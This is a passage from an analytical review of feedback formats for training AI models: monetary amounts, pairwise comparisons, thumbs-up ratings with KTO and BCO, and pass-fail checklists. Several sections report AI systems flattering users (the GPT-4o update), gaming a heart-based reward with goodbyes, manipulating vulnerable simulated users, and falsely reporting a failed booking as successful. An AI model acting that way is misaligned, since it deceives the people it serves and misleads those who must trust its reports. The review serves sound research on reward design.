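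The paper offers two other checks, and neither is convincing. The first finds that the amounts don't follow the logistic curve that Bradley-Terry supposedly implies, but Bradley-Terry assumes that curve for the randomness in judging one pair, not for the spread of gaps across pairs. In the second, a model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons. But the first model was trained to minimise that error, while training on comparisons rewards ever larger gaps. A model that always predicted no gap might also have beaten the one trained on comparisons, and the paper doesn't include that baseline.

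### The three experiments

All three experiments used direct preference optimisation, so they don't compare separate reward models. The score in the loss becomes

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to the answer. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the starting one.

In the first experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, few enough for an assessor to decide which model they preferred overall. Assessors also compared the answers to each prompt and said how much money the improvement was worth. The researchers then used each kind of label to set the proportions of a mixture of the two models. The preferred model got the larger share in 90.3% of 401 cases when they used the amounts, and in 83.3% when they used the comparisons.

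The methods chose different models in only 48 cases. The choice based on amounts succeeded in 44 of these and the choice based on comparisons in 16. These add up to more than 48 because both choices counted as successes when the assessor was indifferent, which must have happened 12 times. In the other 36 cases, the choice based on amounts was right 32 times and the choice based on comparisons four times.

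This is the paper's strongest evidence that the amounts people entered contain useful information, but the advantage is probably somewhat overstated. The researchers had piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results. The overall preference also seems to have come from the same person as the amounts, and someone who has just entered 20, 1 and 1 could base their preference on the total. Strength labels might have resolved many of the 36 cases too, but the experiment didn't include them.

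The second experiment replaced the assessors with a reward model that the researchers had trained further on their own money data. One language model learned from the exact gap between two answers' scores, and another only from which score was higher. Training on gaps improved reward over the starting model by about 50% more than training on comparisons did. The model trained on gaps had a higher reward after 2,000 steps than the other had after more than 14,000, and most of its advantage came from pairs with large gaps. The labels contained no errors and the same reward model judged the results, so the experiment shows the benefit that money amounts could bring if people gave them perfectly. In Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks, however, exact rewards did worse than comparisons.

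The third experiment trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on the human labels.

| Measure | Comparisons | Amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs in the assessor's order | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as rated by Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differed in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differed in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
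| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Whitfill and Slocum conclude that money amounts direct training towards the important cases. The results fit this conclusion, since the model trained on amounts did better on substance and worse on style. But chance is 50% on the first five measures, and neither model did much better than that on held-out pairs overall. Both did worse on pairs that differed in substance. Because the models had barely learned which answers people prefer, they are a poor test of whether a model trained on amounts learns the important preferences first.

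On Arena-Hard, training on amounts produced 55% more wins, but that was only roughly 30 wins against 19 on the benchmark's 500 prompts. The gap of 2.1 percentage points is smaller than its margin of error, which is about 2.7 points if we treat the results as independent samples.

The results also change greatly with β, which is 0.1 in the table. At 0.01, the model trained on amounts ordered 65.0% of held-out pairs correctly and the one trained on comparisons 50.0%. At 0.25, both scored 34.0%, far worse than guessing. The researchers call the results robust because the model trained on amounts never did worse than the other on the measures they repeated. However, such a large change in accuracy from one setting suggests that something in the training or the test was unstable, and the advantage of training on amounts could be anywhere from nothing to 15 points.

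### Stated amounts and real payments

People often say they would pay more than they really do. To justify using amounts that assessors did not actually have to pay, Whitfill and Slocum cite *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005), which covers 28 studies. The median ratio of stated to real amounts was 1.35, and some ratios were far higher. In *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) found that people overstated what they would pay for such goods by an average of 21% across 77 studies. They also found that asking people directly, as Whitfill and Slocum did, was more accurate than inferring amounts from choices among priced products.

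Dividing by the standard deviation would remove the error if everyone overstated every amount by 21%, but Schmidt and Bijmolt found a larger overstatement for more valuable products. If people overstate a $1 improvement by 10% and a $5 improvement by 50%, the ratio between the two amounts grows from 5 to 6.8. The amounts would still be in the right order, but the sizes of the differences between them would no longer be meaningful, so the amounts would not be cardinal.

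Buyers of consumer goods know what they will use the product for, whereas an assessor has to price a better answer to a stranger's question. For example, an assessor who doesn't have an illness may honestly put a low value on correct advice about it, unless they imagine being the person who asked.

In a larger, later study, *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four chatbots, rank them, rate them from 0 to 100, and bid up to $10 for a weekly subscription to each. Under the announced rules, anyone whose bid covered the cost price would pay only that price, so nobody could gain by bidding more or less than a subscription was worth to them. Participants learned afterwards that there were no subscriptions to buy. Bids and ratings put the same chatbot first 72.3% of the time, and all the formats ranked the four chatbots in the same order on average.

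Stable differences between people explained about 62% of the variation in bids that remained after allowing for the chatbot, the topic and technical errors, compared with 23% for ratings. Zero bids made up 18.2% of the total. The average bid was $2.96, and people who misunderstood the payment rules tended to bid about $0.50 more for each of two test questions about the price that they got wrong. Raw bids from different people are therefore less comparable than raw ratings, even though a dollar is a more definite unit than a point on a slider.

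With these personal levels removed, bids and ratings were about equally sensitive. The best chatbot led the generic one by 0.28 standard deviations of the remaining variation in bids and by 0.26 in ratings. Bids had no clear advantage over slider ratings in this study, but Kirk and colleagues compared whole chatbots of similar quality. They didn't test the case that matters most to Whitfill and Slocum, where one rare error outweighs many small improvements.

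Other recent work also leaves the meaning of stated amounts uncertain. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) used similar bidding rules for AI-written text and found that people would pay no premium for style. It treats the bids as hypothetical or only weakly motivated because the payments never took place. *LifeVal* (2026) used stated amounts to rank everyday tasks by the value of AI help, and compared the ranking with household spending, wages and people's reported emotions. These measures explained only about 40% of the variation, but they are imperfect too, so the mismatch doesn't show that the stated amounts were wrong.

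### Other ways to measure the size of a gap

Whitfill and Slocum treat all labels as the preferences of one developer. Comparisons lose further information when the labels come from people who want different things. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that even with unlimited comparisons of two answers to a single prompt, we generally can't tell which answer benefits people more on average, because a small majority may slightly prefer one answer while the minority strongly prefers the other.

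*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures this loss as the best possible average benefit divided by the average benefit that training achieves. Suppose benefits lie between 0 and 1, and people choose the better of two options with probability σ(η × gap), where the gap is the difference in benefit and a larger η means more decisive choices. For large η, no method that gets one comparison per person can guarantee a ratio below about η/2. With η = 20, any such method could achieve only about a tenth of the possible benefit in the worst case. This bound doesn't show how close real preferences come to the worst case.

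Other remedies don't require numbers. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per person, instead of one, are enough to recover how preferences vary across the population if rewards have a fairly simple structure. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) treats numerical values as too hard for people to report and has them state only whether a preference is strong or weak.

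Response times could also help without asking the assessor for anything more. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes that evidence for the better answer builds up at a rate equal to the gap, with random noise, until it reaches a threshold and the assessor chooses. In the paper's units this gives

gap = (p − ½) / t

where p is the share of choices for the better answer and t is the average time. With a gap of 4, people choose the better answer 98.2% of the time and take 0.12 units of time on average. With a gap of 8, the share rises only to 99.97%, but the time falls by almost half. Times could thus separate large gaps that choices alone make look nearly the same.

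Response times would measure how easy a difference is to see, not how much it matters. An assessor can spot a spelling mistake at once but may need several minutes to find a dangerous dose, so the times would make the spelling correction look like the larger improvement. Response times also didn't help Kaufmann and colleagues train a better reward model.

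## Thumbs up and thumbs down as training data

Clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button takes less effort than pricing an improvement, or even comparing two answers. The user has already read the answer, nobody has to produce a second one, and the developer pays nothing for the label. But most users never click. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), 372 users of a chat tool for programmers used the thumbs on about 200 of 36,000 turns in nine weeks, or 0.6%. A popular chatbot has so many users that even rare clicks add up. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on only about 0.1% of its messages, yet Meta assembled a training set with 100,000 hearts, while HelpSteer2 has fewer than 11,000 prompts.

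Users seldom give a thumbs up or thumbs down to two answers to the same prompt, but Bradley-Terry training and direct preference optimisation (DPO) both need such pairs. In *KTO* (2024), Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced a method that needs only single answers marked good or bad. Like DPO, it needs no separate reward model.

### How KTO works

KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point. The method has four steps:

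1. Compute the implied reward of the answer, r = log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]. This is DPO's score without the factor β. If training has made the answer 7.4 times as likely, r is 2.
2. Estimate a reference point z₀, which stands for the average implied reward of the model's own answers. Generating new answers would be slow, so KTO pairs each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt and averages their implied rewards. If the average is negative, it uses zero.
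3. Compute the value v. For a good answer v = σ(β(r − z₀)), and for a bad one v = σ(β(z₀ − r)). A larger β makes v approach its limits of 0 and 1 sooner.
4. Minimise λ(1 − v), where the weight λ is λ_D for good answers and λ_U for bad ones.

The model gains little by moving away from its starting point on all answers, because the reference point z₀ then rises along with r. The two weights, λ_D for good answers and λ_U for bad ones, correct for an imbalance in their numbers. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With ten bad answers for every good one, λ_U would be 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. This departs from prospect theory, in which a typical person feels a loss about 2.25 times as strongly as an equal gain.

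KTO also differs from the ordinary logistic loss in how it treats answers the model gets badly wrong. The table shows both losses for a good answer with λ_D = 1. "Pull" is how strongly each loss pushes the score up.

| β(r − z₀) | KTO loss | KTO pull | Logistic loss | Logistic pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
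| −6 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 6.00 | 1.00 |

At −6, the gradient of the logistic loss is close to its maximum, while KTO's is close to zero. KTO's small gradient helps if a user clicked the wrong button, but it does harm if the label is right and the example is hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO can underfit for this reason.

### KTO's results against preference training

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO in 2024 on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and it matched or beat DPO at every size. Human evaluators chose between a model's answer and one from the OpenAssistant dataset. They preferred the KTO model's answer 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's 62.1%, in 214 comparisons each. KTO also did better than DPO with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model after the researchers threw away 90% of the good answers.

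The researchers derived all of these pass-fail labels from preference datasets by marking each winner good and each loser bad, then dropping the pairing, much as Sun and colleagues did for reward models. They call the assumption behind this "naive", since the loser of a close comparison may be a good answer. In some tests they kept only one answer per prompt, but a person or model had still compared two answers to produce each label. The experiments therefore test a way of learning from pass-fail labels, but can't show how reliably people give them.

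Even the lead over DPO may have little to do with the format. The researchers used different methods to train the same model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by GPT-4. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, BBH contains difficult reasoning tasks, and AlpacaEval 2 uses comparisons judged by GPT-4.

| Method | GSM8K | BBH | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 |
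| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 11.6 |
| KTO with a logarithmic loss | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 |

The last row replaces 1 − v with −log v, so badly wrong examples again have a strong effect on training. KTO then scores about the same as DPO, whose loss is also logarithmic. Most of KTO's advantage therefore seems to come from the flat ends of the curve, and a developer could also flatten the ends of a loss for pairs. The table still suggests that splitting the pairs lowered scores only slightly.

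Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue that KTO handles contradictory labels better than DPO. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A, 40% prefer B, and the starting model is 100 times as likely to write B. With β = 0.1, DPO stops once it has multiplied the odds of A by (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58, so the model still writes B more often. KTO keeps training the model towards A, though ever more weakly. This is an improvement if the 40% made a mistake, but if they want something different, KTO is training the model to disregard them. The researchers note that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

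### BCO's reference point

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, return to the logistic loss and change the reference point. They prove that the logistic losses for a good and a bad answer to the same prompt always add up to more than the DPO loss for the pair. Reducing the sum therefore lowers an upper limit on the DPO loss, but this limit is useful only if the reference point is well placed. For example, if the implied rewards, already multiplied by β, are 12 for the good answer and 9 for the bad one, the DPO loss is 0.05, because it depends only on the gap of 3. With a reference point of zero, the two logistic losses add up to 9.0, nearly all of it from the bad answer's high reward. With a reference point of 10.5, halfway between the two rewards, they add up to 0.40.

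BCO, as the method is known, therefore sets its reference point at

δ = ½ (average reward of good answers + average reward of bad answers)

and updates it during training. KTO's reference point can't fall below zero. If training pushes the rewards of good and bad answers both below zero, as Ethayarajh and colleagues say happens when the learning rate is too high, KTO treats every good answer as a failure. BCO's midpoint moves down with the rewards.

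BCO also corrects for differences in topic between the thumbs-up and thumbs-down sets. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most thumbs-up will be on writing and most thumbs-down on code, and the model may learn to associate the label with the topic. BCO trains a small classifier to estimate, from the prompt alone, the probability that the label is a thumbs-up, and multiplies the loss for each bad answer by the corresponding odds. A bad answer gets a weight of 4 if the estimated probability is 80%, and 0.25 if it is 20%.

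In one test, a model trained with the plain logistic loss beat GPT-3.5's answers 12.2% of the time. Adding the midpoint raised this to 13.8%, adding only the topic weights raised it to 14.8%, and adding both raised it to 16.2%. KTO did worse in the BCO paper than in its own. On Anthropic's HH data it achieved only about half of DPO's improvement, and it failed to improve a small model in two of the tests with simulated thumbs. The simulated thumbs again came from UltraFeedback scores, with a 5 for helpfulness counted as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down, so BCO's main test also used no human clicks.

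Han and colleagues tested more directly how much accuracy a reward model loses without pairs. They took Anthropic's comparisons of helpful answers, kept one random answer from each pair, and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A reward model trained on these single answers was about 3% less accurate on test pairs than one trained on the full pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. That difference is small given that the first model was trained on half as many answers, although its labels also came from comparisons.

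### Negative labels that do not mean "bad"

Developers have since applied these methods to labels that users did not provide. *MR-Align* (2025) uses KTO to make reasoning models more factual. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write like a particular person by treating that person's texts as thumbs-up and other people's as thumbs-down.

Someone else's headline is usually a decent headline, however, and a model that learns to avoid it may also unlearn how to write headlines. In the main test, both KTO and BCO scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning on the person's own texts in all five tasks, as measured by word overlap with what the person had really written (ROUGE-1). Ma and colleagues correct for this with an estimate α of how much the other texts have in common with the person's own:

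negative loss = [L(others) − α L(own)] / (1 − α)

L is the average loss when texts by others count as thumbs-down. Setting α to 0.4 means assuming that 40 of every 100 of these texts could have been the person's own. The method uses the person's real texts to estimate how much those 40 add to the loss, then subtracts that amount, replacing any negative result with zero. With this correction, training beat ordinary fine-tuning in all five tasks. For review writing, the overlap score was 0.298 with KTO, 0.315 with BCO, 0.319 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.353 with the corrected method.

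User reactions have the same problem. Meta's training set labeled every message without a heart as 0, but 99.9% of messages get no heart, so a 0 mostly means that the user did nothing. Meta increased the share of messages with hearts in the training data to 10%, which gives the positive examples more influence, but a 0 still doesn't show that the user disliked the message.

### Training on hearts at Meta

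Meta's experiment is useful because it measured both a gain and its side effects. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with three rewards: helpfulness (weight 0.7), safety (0.3) and predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

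| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Han and colleagues describe the accompanying loss of helpfulness as a 16% drop, but the helpfulness model uses Bradley-Terry scores, which have no natural zero, so the percentage means little. If the 0.25 drop in score were the same on every prompt, assessors would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time.

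The word "bye" spread because users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The moderate version answered one greeting with a goodbye, and the aggressive version kept saying goodbye to users who typed gibberish or "ok". Both asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

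### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more public failure with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which it released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

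OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, along with fresher data and changes to how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said that thumbs "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and so had probably amplified the problem, and that memory made it worse in some cases. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no results for a model trained without the thumbs, so how much they contributed is unknown.

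OpenAI also failed to catch the problem before release. None of its tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI measures the rate of thumbs-up in such trials, among other things, and a model rewarded for thumbs-up should do well on that measure whether or not its answers have improved.

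### The format, the users and the question

The labels in these cases differed from an assessor's judgements in at least two ways besides being pass-fail. They came from people who chose to click, and the button didn't tell those people what to judge. The cases therefore don't show that the pass-fail format itself makes models sycophantic.

The evidence against the thumbs-up/thumbs-down format itself is weak. A thumbs-up can't show whether an answer was excellent or just pleasant, but comparisons can reward flattery too. OpenAI's trials also include side-by-side comparisons by users, and OpenAI reports no warning from them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied answers that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming a delusion. They found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes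 preferred the more distorting answer.

The share of thumbs-up depends heavily on which users choose to click. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with an answer, and 1% of the satisfied and 5% of the dissatisfied click. Out of 10,000 users, 80 click thumbs-up and 100 click thumbs-down, so the answer appears to satisfy only 44%. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated such clicks on UltraFeedback and found that the raw share of thumbs-up was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. They also cite a real system from their own earlier publication, where the raw share was 34% and their corrected estimate was 83%. If both figures are right, dissatisfied users clicked more than nine times as often as satisfied ones. This ratio can't be calculated from the clicks alone, because many combinations of quality and click rates produce the same counts.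 In the simulations, using rough outside knowledge of the click rates reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points.

A reward model may suffer less from this than a satisfaction statistic does. If a share q of users is satisfied, and satisfied and dissatisfied users click at rates a and b, then

odds of a thumbs-up among clicks = q/(1 − q) × a/b

As long as a/b is the same for every answer, it adds the same constant to every score on the logistic scale and leaves the order of the answers unchanged. The order can change if satisfied users click more often on some kinds of answer than on others. Suppose a plain answer satisfies 80% of users and a flattering one 70%. Dissatisfied users click 3% of the time on either answer, but satisfied users click 1% of the time on the plain answer and 3% on the flattering one. Thumbs-up then make up 57% of the clicks on the plain answer and 70% of those on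 the flattering one. Meta's hearts seem to follow this pattern, since they cluster in emotional conversations and farewells.

Feedback from a small group of users can also teach a model to encourage harmful behaviour in that group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a model with KTO on thumbs from simulated users. In conversations resembling therapy, some of these users rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful habits. Even when such users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from what they revealed about themselves, and behaved well with everyone else. The researchers attribute this to the feedback rather than to KTO, and got similar results in early tests with another training method. Because they programmed these users to reward bad advice, the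 study doesn't measure how common such users are.

The third explanation is that a thumbs-up is ambiguous and comes too early. It can mean that the answer was correct, that it was kind, or just "thank you", and users give it before they find out whether the advice worked. In another of Williams and colleagues' simulations, a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Real users also approve of answers that may not serve them well. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher thumbs-up rate than rated conversations did on average. Elsewhere in their data, some people regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, saying things like "it wasn't me". But the thumbs-up ratings also came only from people who chose to click, so they don't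 separate the second explanation from the third. A developer could separate the two by asking a random sample of users for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and asking some of them again a week later.

OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which changes what the signal measures without requiring a finer scale. Having trained assessors mark single answers, with or without a checklist, would change more. The developer chooses which answers they judge, which removes self-selection, and can instruct them in writing to fail an answer that flatters the user or gets a fact wrong. The GPT-4o update is therefore poor evidence against their verdicts. It does point to a weakness that assessors would share with users if they judged only the text of a conversation, because they couldn't see the failed booking or the later regret either. The successes of KTO and BCO are also poor evidence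 for such verdicts, since nobody in those experiments was asked whether a single answer was good enough.

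## Pass-fail labels and checklists in place of comparisons

*SoliReward* describes a project that asked assessors whether a single generated video clip was good enough. The researchers, from Tencent and three Chinese universities, argue that comparisons work badly when both clips come from the same prompt, because such clips are often about equally good. If a runner's legs merge in one clip and her hands melt in the other, assessors comparing the clips have to decide which flaw is worse and may well disagree, whereas assessors giving pass-fail judgements would fail both. The researchers think a tie button helps little, since it is hard to define how close two clips must be to count as tied.

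Assessors gave each clip three separate verdicts:

- **Subject deformity:** whether people, animals and objects keep a plausible shape, without melting, flickering or turning into something else.
- **Physical plausibility:** whether movement, gravity, collisions, and materials such as water and cloth look real.
- **Semantic alignment:** whether the clip shows the subject, action, details and style that the prompt asked for.

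The researchers labelled 250,000 clips for training and 50,000 clips from other video models, such as Google's Veo 3, for testing. Written criteria don't remove doubtful cases, however. An assessor has to choose arbitrarily when a clip is on the border between pass and fail, which is the same difficulty the researchers object to when graders choose between a 3 and a 4.

To compare the formats, five assessors labelled a sample in both.

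| | Single clips | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 77.3% | 54.7% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Chance agreement implied by these figures | 55% | 30% |

The gap in raw agreement exaggerates the advantage of pass-fail labels, because chance agreement was much lower for pairs. Chance agreement of 30% also means that assessors had at least four options for each pair, since it can't fall below 33% with three. The options may have been "A", "B", "both good" and "both bad". "A" and "both good" would then count as a complete disagreement, even if the two assessors had almost the same opinion of the pair. In Hui and Berberich's study of web documents, adding a single tie option halved kappa from 0.50 to 0.25. The gap in agreement therefore doesn't show that pass-fail labels are more consistent than forced choices.

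The sample was also small, so some of the gap in kappa could be due to chance. The paper reports both Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which for labels like these differ only by a correction for sample size. The difference between them implies about 75 clips and 60 pairs.

### Pairs from different prompts

To train a reward model, the researchers turned the verdicts into pairs by assuming that every clip that passed is better than every clip that failed, even if the two come from different prompts. This let them use prompts that had only one clip, or whose clips all passed, which can't supply both a winner and a loser on their own.

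Sun and colleagues give a theoretical reason to pair answers to different prompts. They assume that an assessor picks the better of two answers with probability σ(β × gap), where the gap is the difference in quality and a larger β means a more accurate assessor. They also assume that the quality of answers to one prompt is normally distributed with standard deviation s. If βs = 1, the assessor labels about 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. Answers to different prompts tend to be further apart in quality because average quality also varies between prompts. If these averages are normally distributed with three times the within-prompt variance, the total variance is four times as large and accuracy rises to 77.8%.

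When two answers respond to different prompts, one may win only because its prompt was easier, so a more accurate label isn't always more useful. Sun and colleagues tested this by simulating assessors, using an existing reward model with added noise to label 40,000 pairs. They trained new reward models on the labels and had each one pick the best of 500 answers to each new prompt. Models trained on cross-prompt pairs made better picks. Since each pick was among answers to the same prompt, the models must have learned more than which prompts were easy.

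Cross-prompt pairs helped more when the answers to each prompt were similar. When the researchers used only the two middle-ranked answers out of ten, the reward model often learned nothing useful from same-prompt pairs, and cross-prompt pairs helped a great deal. When they used the best and worst of the ten, cross-prompt pairs helped little.

The method assumes that answers to all prompts can be rated on one scale of quality, and that assessors can judge the difference in quality between a recipe and a condolence letter just as they can between two recipes. A simulated assessor only compares two scores, but a person might not know what it means for a recipe to be better than a condolence letter. The scores may also be partly arbitrary. If the reward model that produced them learned only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, as is usual, its training did not determine how scores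 for different prompts compare.

*SoliReward* needs only the weaker assumption that the standard for a pass stays the same across prompts, because nobody compares clips from different prompts directly. But a still landscape will pass the deformity test more easily than a gymnast, so the reward model may learn to favour landscapes, much as a model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may learn which topics get approval.

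In the *SoliReward* tests, cross-prompt pairs did no better than same-prompt pairs. Accuracy on deformity and physics was 76.7% with cross-prompt pairs and 76.8% with same-prompt pairs, and accuracy on semantic alignment was 76.4% and 76.7% respectively. This fits the simulations, since a pass and a fail usually differ clearly even when they share a prompt. The practical benefit of cross-prompt pairing here is that it leaves fewer labels unused.

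### Treating all passes as equal

The researchers also paired passes with each other and trained the reward model to score them equally. Like Christiano and colleagues, they counted each tie as half a preference for each clip. The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal and 2.02 if they are 4 apart. Without these ties, the reward model might give a few passes very high scores because of some irrelevant feature, which the video model would then learn to produce. The researchers did not tie fails to each other, since one can be much worse than another. Passes can differ too, so the researchers advise using ties only for qualities where two passes are practically equal.

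The next table shows how a video model performed after the researchers trained it with different rewards. VideoAlign is a reward model trained on human comparisons. Human fidelity comes from a public benchmark, VBench2, and motion quality is VideoAlign's own score.

| Reward | Human fidelity | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| VideoAlign | 0.870 | 0.161 |
| SoliReward, ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 0.869 | 0.172 |
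| SoliReward, with ties between passes | 0.900 | 0.330 |

SoliReward with ties beat VideoAlign even on VideoAlign's own measure. With the ordinary loss, the two scored almost the same, so the advantage seems to come from the ties rather than from pass-fail labels being cleaner. Pass-fail labels make such ties easy to find, but a comparison format with a "both good" button could supply them too.

SoliReward also predicted human labels better than VideoAlign. On clips from other video models, it ordered 80.1% of pairs correctly for deformity and physics, compared with 71.6% for VideoAlign. However, the test labels were *SoliReward*'s own pass-fail verdicts, which follow definitions that VideoAlign had not been trained on. The two models also differ in design and training clips. The researchers did not run a fair test of the formats, in which assessors would label the same clips in both ways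 and the same model would be trained on each set of labels.

The researchers compared two ways of using the pass-fail labels. A plain classifier trained with the logistic loss reached 76.0% accuracy, against 78.5% for training on pairs with ties. Adding the logistic loss to the paired loss barely changed accuracy (78.3%) but made the resulting videos worse. The researchers attribute the worse videos to a smaller gap between the scores of passes and fails. This explanation is doubtful, because their reinforcement learning method divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, which removes the effect of the gaps' overall size.

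### Sixty questions about one image

A single pass-fail label for deformity doesn't show whether the problem was a hand or a face. *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used a checklist of 61 yes-no questions for images and 64 for videos, such as "Are the colors bright?" Assessors agreed on about 89% of the answers, a figure that *SoliReward* cites as evidence for the pass-fail format.

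The 89% agreement is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the answers were "yes". If the share was 50%, kappa is 0.78. If it was 90%, kappa is only 0.39, and at 94% it is almost zero. By comparison, the experts in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) agreed on 71.4% of their choices between two reports, but their kappa was 0.43.

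An average over many questions can also hide disagreement on the difficult ones. Suppose assessors agree 98% of the time on the easier half of the questions and 80% of the time on the harder half, where they say "yes" as often as "no". Average agreement is 89%, but kappa on the harder half is 0.60. *VisionReward*'s video checklist includes some very easy questions, such as whether a clip is free of extremely harmful material. The trained model answered that question correctly for every test clip.

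Moreover, assessors did not answer the questions one by one. They chose one option on each of 18 scales for images or 20 for videos, and the researchers derived the yes-no answers from these choices. The scale for clarity, for example, has five options from "very clear" to "completely blurry", which become four questions:

1. Is the image very clear?
2. Is the image clear?
3. Does the image avoid being blurry?
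4. Does the image avoid being completely blurry?

An image graded "clear" gets the answers no, yes, yes, yes to the four yes-no questions. If a second assessor grades it "ordinary", the answers are no, no, yes, yes, so the two assessors agree on three of the four questions. Assessors who picked among the five grades at random would agree on 60% of the questions but choose the same grade 20% of the time. The 89% agreement therefore measures how close people's grades were, and is not evidence that yes-no questions are more reliable than grades.

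### Weights learned from comparisons

*VisionReward* still needs comparisons to combine the answers into a score. A model answers the checklist, each "yes" counts as 1 and each "no" as −1, and the score is a weighted sum. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry loss to choose the weights that best predicted which of two outputs people preferred. This took few comparisons. On one image test, accuracy was 76.5% with 100 pairs and 81.3% with 4,000, and adding more pairs did not improve it further.

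The weights also miss whatever the comparisons leave out. Of the 64 video questions, 35 got a weight of zero, including all four on safety, so a clip could fail every safety question without losing a point. This is probably because hardly any of the compared clips were harmful, so safety never helped to predict a preference. A developer who cares about rare failures would have to set those weights by hand.

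### Factual errors in an overall score

Overall grades of text can similarly fail to reflect important errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers grade 900 outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked. Another group marked which of ten types of error each output contained. The researchers estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall grade most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered it much less.

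This is a good reason to ask about facts separately, but doing so did not solve the problem. In a second experiment, the researchers checked a sample of outputs themselves. The table shows how often each side found factual errors, excluding refusals.

| Tone the model was told to use | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
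| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers missed most of the errors, especially in confident answers, although they had been told to look facts up. This also complicates the first result, because if the workers who marked errors missed most of them, their marks would predict anyone's grades poorly, and factual errors would seem to matter less to the graders than they did.

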